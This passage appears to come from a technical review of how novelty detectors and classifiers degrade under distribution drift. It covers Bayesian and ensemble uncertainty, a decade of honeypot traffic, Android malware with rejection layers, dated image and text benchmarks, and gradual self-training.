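A two-input model shows where the argument holds. Let the prediction be w1·x1 + w2·x2, with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1 on each weight, and noise of variance 1. In all n training inputs, x1 is 1 or −1 and x2 is 0. The variance of the prediction due to uncertainty about the weights is then

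x1² / (1 + n) + x2²

| Training inputs | At (1, 0), familiar | At (10, 0), far along x1 | At (1, 2), new in x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 10 | 4.1 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1 | 4.01 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 4.00 |

Uncertainty vanishes along x1, even ten times further out than any training input, because the model assumes the same straight line continues. Drift could make that assumption false without raising the score. Uncertainty never shrinks along x2, because the data contain no information about w2. The argument therefore holds only for directions the data cover, but slight coverage is enough. If x2 had varied independently in training with a standard deviation of 0.01, a million inputs would reduce the variance at (1, 2) to 0.04.

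Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, prove the corresponding result for neural networks. If an input is always zero in training, and the prior treats its first-layer weight as independent of the other weights, then the posterior of that weight equals its prior. In images of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are always black. If a corner pixel is bright in a new image, networks sampled from the posterior multiply it by different random weights and can disagree.

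In an ordinary ensemble, by contrast, standard training penalises large weights, which drives an unused weight towards zero in every member. The lit corner then has almost no effect on any member's output, however little data the members were trained on. So the contraction argument fails for a wholly new direction, but an ordinary ensemble can still miss the novelty.

Ignoring new directions in the input can also help a network stay accurate. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, a Bayesian ResNet-20 was right 44% of the time, and an ordinarily trained one 69%. The random weights that could reveal a change in the input also disturb the network's answer when the change is harmless. An operator could use the Bayesian network only as a detector, but Izmailov and colleagues needed hours on eight processors to sample even small Bayesian networks accurately.

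### Shared errors and deliberate variety

Suppose each member of a large ensemble has a typical error e, and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. Averaging can't reduce the error below e√ρ, while the typical spread between members is e√(1 − ρ). *Neural means and kernel corrections for operator learning* (2026) measured correlations of 0.86 to 0.96 between networks from three architecture families that approximate engineering simulations. With e = 4.7% and ρ = 0.9, averaging leaves an error of about 4.5%, but the spread is only 1.5%, so using the spread to estimate the error would understate it by a factor of three.

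That study did not test drift, and it attributes the shared error mainly to noise in the simulated data. It does show that changing the architecture leaves errors correlated when the members learn from the same flawed data. Drift could add another shared error. If it made every member's prediction ten units too high, their disagreement would not change. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) notes that measuring disagreement does not explicitly compare new inputs with the training inputs, so engineers have to check whether members diverge on unfamiliar inputs.

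Small shifts may be the hardest to detect. *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) used artificial data to test models that estimate the effect of a treatment on each individual. Under strong shift, the disagreement among five networks had a correlation of 0.83 with their error. Under moderate and mild shift, the networks learned nearly identical functions and the correlation was about 0.04. If gradual drift behaved similarly, an ensemble would give little warning in the early years. However, the three levels of shift were separate datasets, and nobody has yet observed a single ensemble begin to give warning as shift increases.

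Evidence that deliberately varying an ensemble's members helps is mixed. Abe and colleagues also tested ensembles that combined different architectures, and disagreement again added little once they accounted for each member's own uncertainty. Varying the training data looks more promising. In *ST-LoRA* (2026), a study of models that label crops in images, members that had also trained on altered images gave more robust predictions and better-calibrated uncertainty under shift than members that differed only in their optimisation path. But training on altered images can make each network more robust by itself, so the gain may not come from disagreement, and the alterations cover only changes that the engineers thought to include.

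## A decade of network traffic and Android malware

Security researchers have dated records, so they can train a detector on early years and test it on later ones. Most image benchmarks compare one collection of photographs with another, so they can't show how a detector's performance changes over time. Two of the longest security records cover connections to decoy computers at Kyoto University from 2006 to 2015 and Android apps from 2013 to 2025.

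### Ten years of connections to decoy computers

*AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) tested eleven novelty detectors on Kyoto-2006+, a record of traffic to 348 honeypots. A honeypot attracts attackers by imitating an ordinary computer with security holes. Each connection has fourteen features, including its type of service, duration and number of bytes sent. The detectors learn without labels, and a good one gives attacks higher novelty scores than normal connections.

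Dragoi and colleagues trained the detectors on data from 2006–2010, then tested them on other data from the same years and on data from 2011–2013 and 2014–2015. The table gives the AUROC for six of the eleven detectors.

| Detector | What raises the novelty score | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepSVDD | Distance from a centre in learned features | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
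| Local outlier factor | Being more isolated than one's neighbours | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Isolation forest | Being easy to separate with random splits | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| COPOD | Extreme values of the features | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| BERT | Hidden features that are hard to predict from the rest | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| Autoencoder | Poor reconstruction after compression | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

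On data from the last two years, seven of the eleven detectors had an AUROC between 0.20 and 0.35. The other four were close to 0.5, including SO-GAAL, which had been close to 0.5 from the start. The autoencoder ranked about 80% of the pairs of one normal and one anomalous example in the wrong order. An operator could in principle reverse a detector's scores, but would need recent labels to know that they had inverted.

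Early performance was a poor predictor of later performance. BERT and the autoencoder started only 0.04 apart, but by 2011–2013 the autoencoder had fallen below chance while BERT had slightly improved.

### Why the ranking inverted

Dragoi and colleagues compared the years using optimal transport, which measures how far one set of data points must move to match another. In 2014–2015, normal traffic was far from the normal traffic of the training years, while attacks were close to it. A detector that scores inputs by their distance from the training data will therefore tend to rate normal traffic as more novel than attacks.

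The detectors may therefore have been measuring novelty correctly. Normal connections from the later years differed from the 2006–2010 training data, so flagging them as novel was right. But operators want to find attacks, and differing from that data was no longer a sign of an attack.

Changes in normal traffic and changes in attacks can also offset each other for a while. BERT got worse at recognising normal traffic from month to month, but its AUROC rose slightly in 2011–2013 because the attacks of those years were easier to detect. Its performance on normal traffic then dropped suddenly shortly before 2014, which could not have been predicted from the 2011–2013 AUROC.

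The drift was uneven. DNS traffic (requests that look up the address behind a domain name) rose from 4% of the total in 2013 to 37% in 2014, which Dragoi and colleagues consider one possible cause of the collapse. Both final test years come after this jump, so the inversion may largely reflect a single event. Extrapolating from the three periods to decades would therefore be risky.

The data are also unusual in that 89.5% of the connections are anomalies. Honeypots don't open connections themselves, so almost everything that reaches them is unsolicited. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of anomalies, but the few normal connections may not resemble those of an ordinary office network. Dragoi and colleagues chose this record because it drifts and existing methods had not solved it. They also examined several sets of system logs and found no clear drift.

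Better use of the old data helped only a little. *AnoShift* compared three ways of training BERT on data from 2006–2010: training on all the years together, fine-tuning on one year after another, and distillation, in which a new network learns from each year's data while also imitating the previous year's network. Distillation raised the AUROC on later years by just over 3% on average. A gain of that size would leave a score of 0.28 far below the 0.5 expected by chance.

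### New normal behaviour and real attacks

In *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (2023), Han, Wang and colleagues addressed shifts in normal data, such as those caused by new software patches, devices and protocols. They argue that a detector trained only on normal data is immune to changes in attacks but suffers more when normal behaviour changes. The Kyoto results support the second claim and count against the first. If new attacks resemble old normal traffic, a detector that has learned only what is normal will accept them.

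They also explain why this kind of drift is hard to handle without labels. A classifier with several known classes can treat an input that fits none of them as drift. An anomaly detector has only one known class, so harmless new behaviour and real attacks both fall outside it. A person has to look at some of the new inputs to tell them apart.

Their method, OWAD, tries to keep that work small:

1. Rescale the detector's raw outputs, which often crowd together. In their example, old and new inputs all score between 0.9 and 1.0.
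2. Run a statistical test of whether recent outputs still follow the old distribution.
3. If they don't, find a small set of recent inputs that accounts for most of the change, and ask analysts to label it.
4. Update the model on the inputs that turn out to be normal, while penalising changes to weights that still matter for the old data.

Han and colleagues report that OWAD adapted better than earlier methods, with fewer labels, in three security applications. They also tried it on logs from an electricity company's control system. In *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection*, Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025) later replaced the analysts' labels with pseudo-labels, which the system generates itself.

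### Twelve years of Android apps

*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) covers just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, for which data were unavailable. About 37% are malware. An app counts as malware if at least four antivirus engines flag it and as benign if none does. The dataset excludes apps flagged by one to three engines. The classifiers use 4,561 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests a particular permission.

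LAMDA tests malware classifiers, not novelty detectors, so a miss here is a malicious app that the classifier labels benign. It is relevant to novelty detection because it provides a long record of the errors a novelty detector would have to catch. Haque and colleagues trained four classifiers on data from 2013–2014 and never updated them. The table shows the results for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and for a neural network.

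| Test years | LightGBM: missed malware | LightGBM: false alarms | LightGBM: AUROC | Network: missed malware | Network: false alarms | Network: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.996 | 2.5% | 2.6% | 0.995 |
| 2016–2017 | 51% | 1.9% | 0.74 | 52% | 4.0% | 0.83 |
| 2018–2025 | 64% | 1.3% | 0.78 | 64% | 1.1% | 0.84 |

The AUROC here measures how well the scores rank malicious apps above benign ones. LightGBM's ranking got much worse at first, with the share of malicious-benign pairs in the wrong order rising from 0.4% to about 26%. Between the second and third periods, though, the ranking improved slightly while the classifier missed more malware and raised fewer false alarms. This would happen if the scores of both malicious and benign apps fell while the threshold stayed fixed. Much of the later failure therefore seems to come from the threshold, although no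 threshold could have restored the accuracy of 2013–2014.

An operator who checked only the alarms might not notice that LightGBM was missing more malware. If one app in ten were malicious, LightGBM with its 2013–2014 error rates would flag 12.2% of all apps, and 80% of its alarms would be correct. With its 2018–2025 error rates, it would miss nearly two thirds of the malware. But it would flag only 4.8% of all apps, and 75% of its alarms would be correct, so the operator would see fewer alarms and almost the same precision.

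The errors did not grow steadily. In Haque and colleagues' yearly results, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and the share of malware caught) fell sharply from 2016 to 2017, recovered somewhat in 2019–2022 and fell sharply again from 2023 to 2024. Malware samples were scarce in 2017 and from 2023 onwards, which lowers F1 even if the error rates stay the same, so the two falls may overstate the change in error rates. But the miss rates also varied from year to year, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points in the middle period and 23 in the last.

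The researchers ran the same kind of test on API Graph, an older collection of Android apps. LightGBM, trained on apps from 2012, missed 22% of malware in 2013, 48% in 2014 and 45% in 2015–2018. Its AUROC was still 0.96 in the last two periods, and it flagged only about 0.5% of benign apps. A lower threshold would probably have caught much of the missed malware with a modest increase in false alarms. Here, the miss rate rose mostly within the first two years and then levelled off.

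Two recent studies of Windows malware measured the threshold problem more directly. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a LightGBM classifier trained on three months of files, with a threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In later months its AUROC never fell below 0.9986, but its false-alarm rate reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Malware from families absent from the training data also grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware, and the classifier caught less of it.

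*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) reports no significant decline in detection over nine months at a fixed threshold. On another collection of files from a different period, the detector still ranked files well, but the old thresholds missed about half the malware, a failure that the nine-month test did not predict.

### Rejecting apps that the classifier may get wrong

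A rejection layer works as a novelty detector for a classifier. It holds back predictions that look unreliable and sends those apps to an analyst. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, developed one called Transcendent, which improves on the earlier system Transcend. It has four steps:

1. Set aside some labelled apps for calibration.
2. Give each app a nonconformity score, which measures how poorly it fits a class.
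3. When the classifier labels a new app, compute the share of calibration apps in that class whose scores are at least as high. This share is the app's credibility.
4. Reject the prediction if the credibility is below a threshold for that class.

Credibility is almost the same as the conformal p-value of Bates and colleagues, computed within one class. Their guarantee assumes exchangeability, which drift breaks. Transcendent makes use of this by treating low credibility as a sign of drift.

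Barbero and colleagues used about 259,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious. They trained and calibrated on 2014 and tested on each of the next 48 months without retraining. They chose rejection thresholds to maximise F1 on the accepted apps while rejecting fewer than 15%.

Without rejection, F1 averaged between 0.44 and 0.48 over the four years. On the accepted apps it averaged between 0.76 and 0.95, depending on the variant of Transcendent. Two of the variants kept F1 above 0.8 for two years, which doubled the classifier's useful life, but their performance still declined. When the researchers instead rejected apps using the classifier's own probabilities, F1 averaged only 0.39 to 0.53.

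The rejection rate started close to its calibrated level and rose slowly each year. On average, the system rejected 26 apps a day, compared with the roughly 20 it would have rejected at a rate of 15%. It rejected a larger share of malware in the months when the classifier did worse, while the share of benign apps it rejected stayed fairly stable. The system exceeded its limit, so it failed as a calibrated detector, but the excess was a useful sign that the classifier was ageing.

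Barbero and colleagues also state that, for two variants, the classifier would have misclassified every rejected app, because F1 on those apps was zero. But F1 doesn't count benign apps correctly labeled benign, so a score of zero means only that the classifier would have caught none of the rejected malware.

The original Transcend paper simulated drift by joining two datasets. By one measure, the difference between training and test data was 697 for that combination but averaged 190 for the naturally drifting apps. Tests that join datasets can therefore make drift look easier to detect than it is.

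Barbero and colleagues recommend treating a rising rejection rate as a sign that the model needs attention. Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, tested that signal on six families of Windows malware. They correlated Transcendent's rejection rate in one two-month window with the change in accuracy in the next. The average correlation was 0.23 for one variant and −0.08 for another, although it reached 0.85 for one pair of families. This suggests that the rejection rate alone is an unreliable early warning, but the result may not carry over to ordinary malware detection because the classifiers were small decision trees that distinguished between families.

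### What rejection gains without new labels

In *DRMD*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct labels and penalising wrong ones. One version could also reject an app instead of labelling it, which earned a reward when the label would have been wrong. They tested the method on the apps that Barbero and colleagues had used and on a newer set from 2021–2023, training on the first year of each. They used two descriptions of each app, one with 10,000 features and one with 379.

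The table gives the average monthly F1 with no rejection, when the 400 least certain apps are rejected each month (roughly 9% of arrivals), and when the network selects which apps to reject. In the last column, the network rejects nothing but is retrained on 50 newly labelled apps a month.

| Data | No rejection | 400 rejected | Learned rejection (apps a month) | 50 new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
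| 2014–2018, 10,000 features | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.61 (242) | 0.71 |
| 2014–2018, 379 features | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 (592) | 0.60 |
| 2021–2023, 10,000 features | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.67 (53) | 0.72 |
| 2021–2023, 379 features | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.54 (630) | 0.45 |

Rejection helped in all four settings, but by varying amounts. Fifty labels a month helped more than 400 rejections on the older data, but less on the newer data. Learned rejection was most efficient on the newer data with 10,000 features, where 53 rejections a month did almost as well as rejecting the 200 least certain apps (0.67 against 0.68). It had no such advantage on the older data with the same features. McFadden and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so small differences mean little.

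The network rejected far more apps when it used the smaller set of features. McFadden and colleagues suggest that having fewer features made its predictions less certain. The number of rejections can therefore depend heavily on how engineers describe the inputs, even when the apps are the same.

### Rejection scores also age

A rejection layer is useful only if its score stays higher for wrong predictions than for right ones. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tracked sixteen such scores over the 30 months to December 2024. They trained the classifiers on apps from 2021 and updated them every month with 400 new labels.

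They measured the share of each month's errors found among the 400 apps with the most suspicious scores. Choosing 400 apps at random would have found 11.7% of the errors. They also computed an AUROC for errors, which measures how well a score ranks misclassified apps above correctly classified ones.

| Score | Errors among the top 400 | AUROC, first six months | AUROC, last six months |
|---|---|---|---|
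| DRMD's confidence | 30.6% | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Confidence of a small neural network (DeepDrebin) | 30.3% | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Transcendent on DeepDrebin | 26.7% | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Distance from class centres (CADE) | 18.0% | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Mismatch with nearest training apps (HCC) | 17.2% | 0.62 | 0.48 |

All sixteen scores detected errors better than chance, but each found fewer than a third of them. For thirteen of the sixteen, the AUROC for errors tended to fall over time, even though the classifiers received new labels every month.

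CADE is a distance detector, and its failure resembles the one on Kyoto's traffic. Among the 1% of apps it rated most familiar, the classifier mislabelled 16.8%, about twice the average error rate of 8.1%. Those errors would pass any rejection threshold an operator was likely to choose. DRMD had a milder form of the problem, with an error rate of 13% on its most confident 1%.

Transcendent ranked errors no better than its underlying classifiers did, and its ranking worsened faster. One reason may be its nonconformity score. For a linear classifier, Barbero and colleagues suggest using closeness to the decision boundary, which is another measure of low confidence. A new kind of malware that falls far from the boundary on the benign side would then look credible.

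Transcendent still improved the predictions that it accepted. For the version in the table, F1 rose from 38.4% on all apps to 45.4% on the accepted ones. For nine of the sixteen scores, rejection lowered F1, because it held back correct detections of malware faster than it removed mistakes. (Herzog and colleagues set Transcendent's thresholds without labels, which differs from the original method, so the low F1 values don't directly contradict the earlier results.)

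They also tested whether regular recalibration would control the workload. At the start of each month, they reset every threshold so that it would have rejected an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months. This kept rejections closer to the target than a frozen threshold did, but thirteen scores still rejected too few apps, usually by a margin that widened over time. Three rejected too many, and the worst rejected 23.6% of apps, about twice its quota.

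A score that ranks errors badly could make later errors more likely, because analysts often use the same score to choose which apps to label for retraining. Herzog and colleagues warn that it can waste those labels on uninformative apps. But in one case, on the older AndroZoo dataset with 50 labels a month, the DeepDrebin classifier's F1 rose by 1.8 percentage points a month even as its AUROC for errors fell from 0.76 to 0.46. By the end, its wrong predictions tended to be slightly more confident than its right ones, so a rejection layer based on this confidence would have done worse than chance at finding errors.

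## Image and language models tested on later years

Malware changes partly because its writers want to avoid detection, but photographs, medical records and everyday language drift without anyone trying to fool a model. Their drift is therefore closer to what most systems will face. Researchers now have dated collections of such data, but use them mostly to test classifiers and less often to track a novelty detector across periods.

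### Dated photographs, records and headlines

In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) assembled five dated datasets with six tasks. They trained ordinary classifiers on the early years and compared how well they did on held-out data from those years and on data from later years. The figures are accuracies, except for predicting deaths in hospital, where they are AUROCs.

| Task | Years | What changes | Training years | Later years |
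|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of a student in a US yearbook portrait | 1930–2013 | Fashion, social norms, population | 98% | 80% |
| Land use in a satellite image | 2002–2017 | Human activity on the ground | 58% | 54% |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2019 | Treatments and patients | 73% | 61% |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2019 | Treatments and patients | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Topic of a news headline | 2012–2018 | Events and style | 79% | 70% |
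| Field of a research preprint, from its title | 2007–2022 | Terms that move between fields | 54% | 46% |

Performance on the satellite task and both hospital tasks declined gradually as the test years got further from the training years. For the hospital tasks, the evidence for this decline comes from only two later blocks of three years each. The yearbook classifiers, trained on portraits from before 1970, had fluctuating performance and did better on 1991–1996 than on 1981–1986. On headlines and preprints, performance in the worst later year was less than two percentage points below the average across later years, so much of the loss seems to have come soon after the training years ended.

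These losses are probably larger than usual, because Yao and colleagues chose datasets where performance dropped substantially. They tried a dozen other training methods, including some designed to learn features that stay stable over time, but none was consistently better than ordinary training.

CLEAR, another dated collection, sorts web photographs into ten successive periods. It has a larger version, CLEAR100, and a smaller one, CLEAR10. Its classes stay the same while the pictures change, so its drift is mainly covariate shift. The Wild-Time tasks also have fixed labels, so to test novelty detection on either collection, researchers have to bring in novel images from elsewhere.

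### Novelty detection over ten periods

*Temp-SCONE* (Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues, 2025) extends an earlier method, SCONE, which trains a classifier on labelled familiar images and an unlabelled mixture of familiar, altered and novel ones. SCONE pushes the energy scores of familiar and altered images below a negative margin and those of novel images above zero, so that harmlessly altered images don't score as novel.

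Temp-SCONE adds a training penalty for changes in the model's confidence from one period to the next. It tracks the share of familiar and altered images on which the model's confidence falls below a fixed level. A variant uses average confidence instead.

The researchers tested both methods on the ten periods of CLEAR, using pictures of places as the novel images, and on seven periods of yearbook portraits, using faces from another dataset as the novel images. With a vision transformer, Temp-SCONE was generally steadier and missed fewer novel images. With a convolutional network on CLEAR, its detection results were mixed. The paper shows these results only in graphs, so it gives no exact error for the first and last periods.

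Temp-SCONE's penalty did not help on a sequence of four unrelated image datasets. When the familiar images switched from the first dataset to the second, SCONE's miss rate on one set of novel scenes rose from 4% to 45%, and Temp-SCONE's rose from 4% to 49%. Naiknaware and colleagues explain that the penalty assumes gradual drift.

Naiknaware and Sekeh (2026), in *T-QPM*, report errors for every period of CLEAR. Their baseline, DPM, uses a frozen copy of CLIP to compare an image with the names of the known classes and with the typical pattern of class probabilities for each class. T-QPM recomputes those typical patterns from new labelled images in every period, and it also uses a caption for each image. Its score combines four comparisons:

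familiarity = A + βB − γC − ηD

A measures how well the image matches the class names, and B measures how well it matches the current typical patterns. C and D measure the same two things for the caption. The two caption terms count against familiarity because a novel image may have a caption that fits a known class. An accurate caption of a familiar image would also fit a known class, so the method depends on the balance between the terms. Training adjusts only β and η, and it penalises instability over time much as Temp-SCONE does.

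The table gives the miss rates on CLEAR100 when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images. The novel images come from five collections of captioned pictures.

| Novel images | DPM, first period | DPM, last period | T-QPM, first period | T-QPM, last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 41.5% | 47.7% | 13.6% | 20.5% |
| Visual Genome | 44.3% | 50.9% | 12.9% | 19.5% |
| Flickr30K | 23.0% | 27.3% | 5.9% | 9.1% |
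| ImageNet-1K | 18.0% | 23.0% | 4.0% | 7.7% |
| CC12M | 10.2% | 13.2% | 1.5% | 3.8% |

T-QPM missed far fewer novel images than DPM throughout, but its miss rate rose by about as many percentage points. In proportion to its starting level, T-QPM's miss rate rose faster than DPM's on all five collections. Naiknaware and Sekeh state that T-QPM degrades significantly more slowly, which is true of the AUROC for COCO. It fell from 0.974 to 0.956 with T-QPM and from 0.883 to 0.848 with DPM.

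DPM's miss rate on COCO stayed between 41% and 42% for the first four periods, then rose by about one point per period. An operator extrapolating from the early periods would have expected almost no increase. Neither method trains on its own labels, so the error grew with drift, and the experiment could not reveal compounding.

(The paper has similar tables for CLEAR10 and for Core50, a set of recording sessions with different backgrounds and lighting. All of the Core50 miss rates are identical in the eighth and ninth periods, to two decimal places, which is implausible for separate measurements. The CLEAR100 figures have no such repetition.)

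Real drift would differ from these tests in several ways. The change from period to period is real, but the researchers created the altered images by adding noise and blur for Temp-SCONE, and blur and JPEG compression for T-QPM. Both methods train on the same kinds of damage used in the test. The collection of novel images stays the same throughout each dated test, and Temp-SCONE's training mixture includes unlabelled images from that collection. Both methods also receive new labelled data in every period, which a detector left alone for decades would not.

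The tests also don't measure calibration. T-QPM sets a threshold in the first period that flags about 1% of familiar training images, then keeps it fixed. But the published miss rates use a new threshold for each period, so neither they nor the AUROCs show how many false alarms the fixed threshold would raise in the tenth period.

### A century of portraits

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) tested classifiers on 37,921 yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013. For each of 104 years, they trained every model on all portraits up to that year and tested it on every year in the collection. The results form a matrix with training cutoffs as rows and test years as columns. The row for 1944, for example, shows how a model trained on portraits up to 1944 performs on portraits from each later year.

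They compared twelve networks trained only on the portraits with nine pretrained image encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2. They froze the encoders and trained only a linear classifier on top. The twelve networks came from four families, each in three sizes:

- multilayer perceptrons, which have no built-in knowledge of how pixels are arranged
- convolutional networks, which look for local patterns anywhere in the image
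- residual networks, which are convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers
- vision transformers, which compare patches of the image with one another

The table averages the published results within each family. The decline is the difference between accuracy in the last training year and average accuracy in later years. The fifth column gives the decline as a share of the accuracy above 50%, since guessing would be right about half the time.

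| Family | Last training year | Later years | Decline (points) | Share of above-chance accuracy lost | Decline after a 1944 cutoff (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 90.7% | 77.4% | 13.3 | 33% | 16.7 |
| Residual | 88.7% | 75.6% | 13.1 | 34% | 16.2 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 80.0% | 69.3% | 10.7 | 36% | 12.4 |
| Vision transformer | 72.9% | 63.7% | 9.2 | 40% | 20.3 |
| Pretrained and frozen | 71.8% | 62.6% | 9.1 | 42% | 21.4 |

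Holzinger and Colletti's results give little reason to think that pretraining flattens the decline in accuracy. Pretrained encoders lost fewer percentage points on average, but they started with less accuracy and lost a larger share of it. They were also less accurate than the convolutional networks in later years, and after a 1944 cutoff they lost more percentage points as well. Holzinger and Colletti nevertheless conclude that pretrained encoders decline more gradually, and that the models with the best accuracy in their own period degrade fastest because they rely on details specific to that period.

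Some years are harder than others, so the decline does not depend on time alone. With a 1978 cutoff, every family did between 1.4 and 5.9 points better on later years than on 1978.

The study also plots accuracy against the gap between training and testing, and every model is close to chance at the longest gaps. But a gap of 90 years is possible only for models trained on the earliest portraits, which are so few that Yao and colleagues left out everything before 1930. Models trained only on portraits from 1905 were mostly at chance from the start. The plot therefore doesn't establish that a good classifier would lose all its skill in a century.

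### Language and confidence after the training data end

Holzinger and Colletti ran the same kind of test on Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, where the models predicted a rating of one to five stars. Recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, had the largest increases in error, but on average they were still more accurate on later reviews than any of the seven frozen language encoders. One of those encoders, DeBERTa-v3, was the steadiest model on the reviews, but on research preprints from 2000 to 2025 it lost 6.5 points of AUROC, about twice as much as most models.

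In *Predict the Future from the Past?*, Guo, Hu and Yang (2023) trained language models on data up to one month and tested them on the next. They used 418,893 posts about shares from 2014 to 2016, which the users themselves had marked as optimistic or pessimistic. When they updated BERT each month, its average F1 was 79.1% on the current month and 75.8% on the next. The drop tended to be larger when the link between words and sentiment had changed more, with a rank correlation of 0.39. They also report that an out-of-distribution detector could identify the posts responsible for the decline.

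GPT-3.5, a much larger model tested without fine-tuning, scored 66.4% on the current month and 67.5% on the next. Its training data covered the whole period, so these scores don't show that it is robust to data from after its training.

Guo and colleagues measured F1 one month ahead, not confidence over increasingly long periods. Their results therefore don't establish whether a language model becomes less confident about events after its training data end, or whether its confidence keeps falling for later events.

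Whether a language model's confidence falls on questions about later years may depend on the kind of question. If a question concerns a product launched after training, the model has no stored answer, and its confidence might fall. If the question is who holds a certain office, the model has an old answer and no evidence that it is out of date. Suppose a model answers such questions with 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time when training ends, and each year 10% of its still-correct answers become permanently outdated. Its accuracy would be 56% after five years and 33% after ten. Its confidence could still be 95%, because the questions haven't changed, and a detector that flags low confidence would then raise no extra alarms. A useful test would separate these two kinds of question and group them by the number of years since the training data ended.

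### From small classifiers to large pretrained models

The rates of decline in these studies probably don't apply to today's largest models. The biggest image encoder in *Drift Happens* has only 93 million parameters. The study also froze its image encoders and used portraits of only 32 × 32 pixels. Fully training the encoders or using higher-resolution images could change the ranking.

The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over. DPM uses a frozen CLIP model with broad pretraining, and it still missed more novel images as CLEAR's familiar classes changed. Li and colleagues found that larger models still lose some of the information needed to detect novelty, which also suggests that scale reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

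Pretraining data can also overlap with the test data, as with *ImageNet-OOD*. Even if a portrait classifier's training photographs stop at 1944, its pretrained encoder may have learned from thousands taken in 1990. Holzinger and Colletti similarly suggest that losses on preprints were small because the shared language encoder had already learned the later vocabulary. A test without this overlap needs data created after pretraining ended. For CLIP, which dates from 2021, such a test could so far cover only about five years.

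## Models that retrain on their own labels

Most frozen classifiers lose accuracy as their training data age, so engineers usually update a model that stays in service for years. New inputs arrive through normal use, but someone has to supply the correct labels, such as an analyst who examines each suspicious app or a doctor who reads each scan. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) argue that repeatedly collecting large labelled datasets can be impractical, and give the example of brain–machine interfaces, whose signals change within a day.

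A model can instead label the new inputs itself and learn from those labels. This avoids labeling by hand, but errors can carry over directly from one period to the next, because next year's model can learn the same mistake from a wrong label in this year's training data.

### Self-training step by step

Kumar and colleagues study a procedure called gradual self-training:

1. Train a classifier on labelled data from the first period.
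2. Use it to assign pseudo-labels to the inputs of the next period.
3. Train a new classifier on the pseudo-labels as if they were correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each later period.

With two classes, −1 and 1, the new classifier θ_t minimises

Σ_x ℓ(M_θ(x), sign(M_θ(t−1)(x)))

where M_θ(x) is a classifier's score for input x, its sign is the predicted class, and ℓ penalises disagreement with the pseudo-label. The true label does not appear in the formula.

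Suppose one class covers −2 to −1, the other covers 1 to 2, and the model's boundary is at 0. Each period, both classes move 0.8 to the right. After one period they cover −1.2 to −0.2 and 1.8 to 2.8, so the old boundary still labels every input correctly. Training on those labels moves the boundary to 0.8, midway between the classes, and the process can continue indefinitely. If the first update came only after three periods, both classes would lie to the right of the old boundary. The model would give every input the same pseudo-label, so training on those labels could not separate the classes.

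Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in the yearbook portraits. They trained a classifier on the first 2,000 portraits (1905–1935) with labels, adapted it on the next 14,000 without labels, and tested it on portraits from 1969–1973. They also tested handwritten digits rotated gradually by up to 60 degrees. The table gives accuracy at the end of each sequence.

| Method | Portraits | Rotated digits |
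|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75.3% | 31.9% |
| Self-training on the final period only | 76.9% | 33.0% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images together | 78.9% | 38.0% |
| Gradual self-training | 83.8% | 87.9% |

Gradual self-training did best but did not stop the decline. The portrait classifier had been about 98% accurate on other portraits from its training years.

The method relies on regularisation (restrictions that favour simpler classifiers) to make the classifier change. The old classifier already fits its own pseudo-labels perfectly, so without regularisation, training can leave its predictions unchanged. In a separate comparison, removing regularisation lowered accuracy on the portraits from 82.6% to 76.5%.

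For gradual self-training to work, the inputs also have to pass through intermediate forms. When Kumar and colleagues replaced upright digits with fully rotated ones a few per cent at a time, the method reached only 33.5%, about the same as adapting directly to the final period. It would suit a camera that slowly tilts, but not a fleet whose old cameras are replaced, a few at a time, with very different ones.

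### Error that can double with each update

Kumar and colleagues also prove how much damage one update can do. They use a loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and falls to 0 as a correct answer gets further from the boundary, so the average loss is never below the error rate. With high probability,

new loss ≤ 2 / (1 − ρR) × old loss + α* + sampling error

Here ρ is the furthest that any input moves between periods, and R limits the size of the classifier's weights. Training favors a boundary at least 1/R from the inputs. α* is the lowest loss that any permitted classifier could achieve on the new data.

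The theorem assumes a linear classifier, two classes whose proportions stay constant, and a ρ smaller than 1/R. In the example with two moving classes, a shift of 0.8 was safe because each class started a distance of 1 from the boundary.

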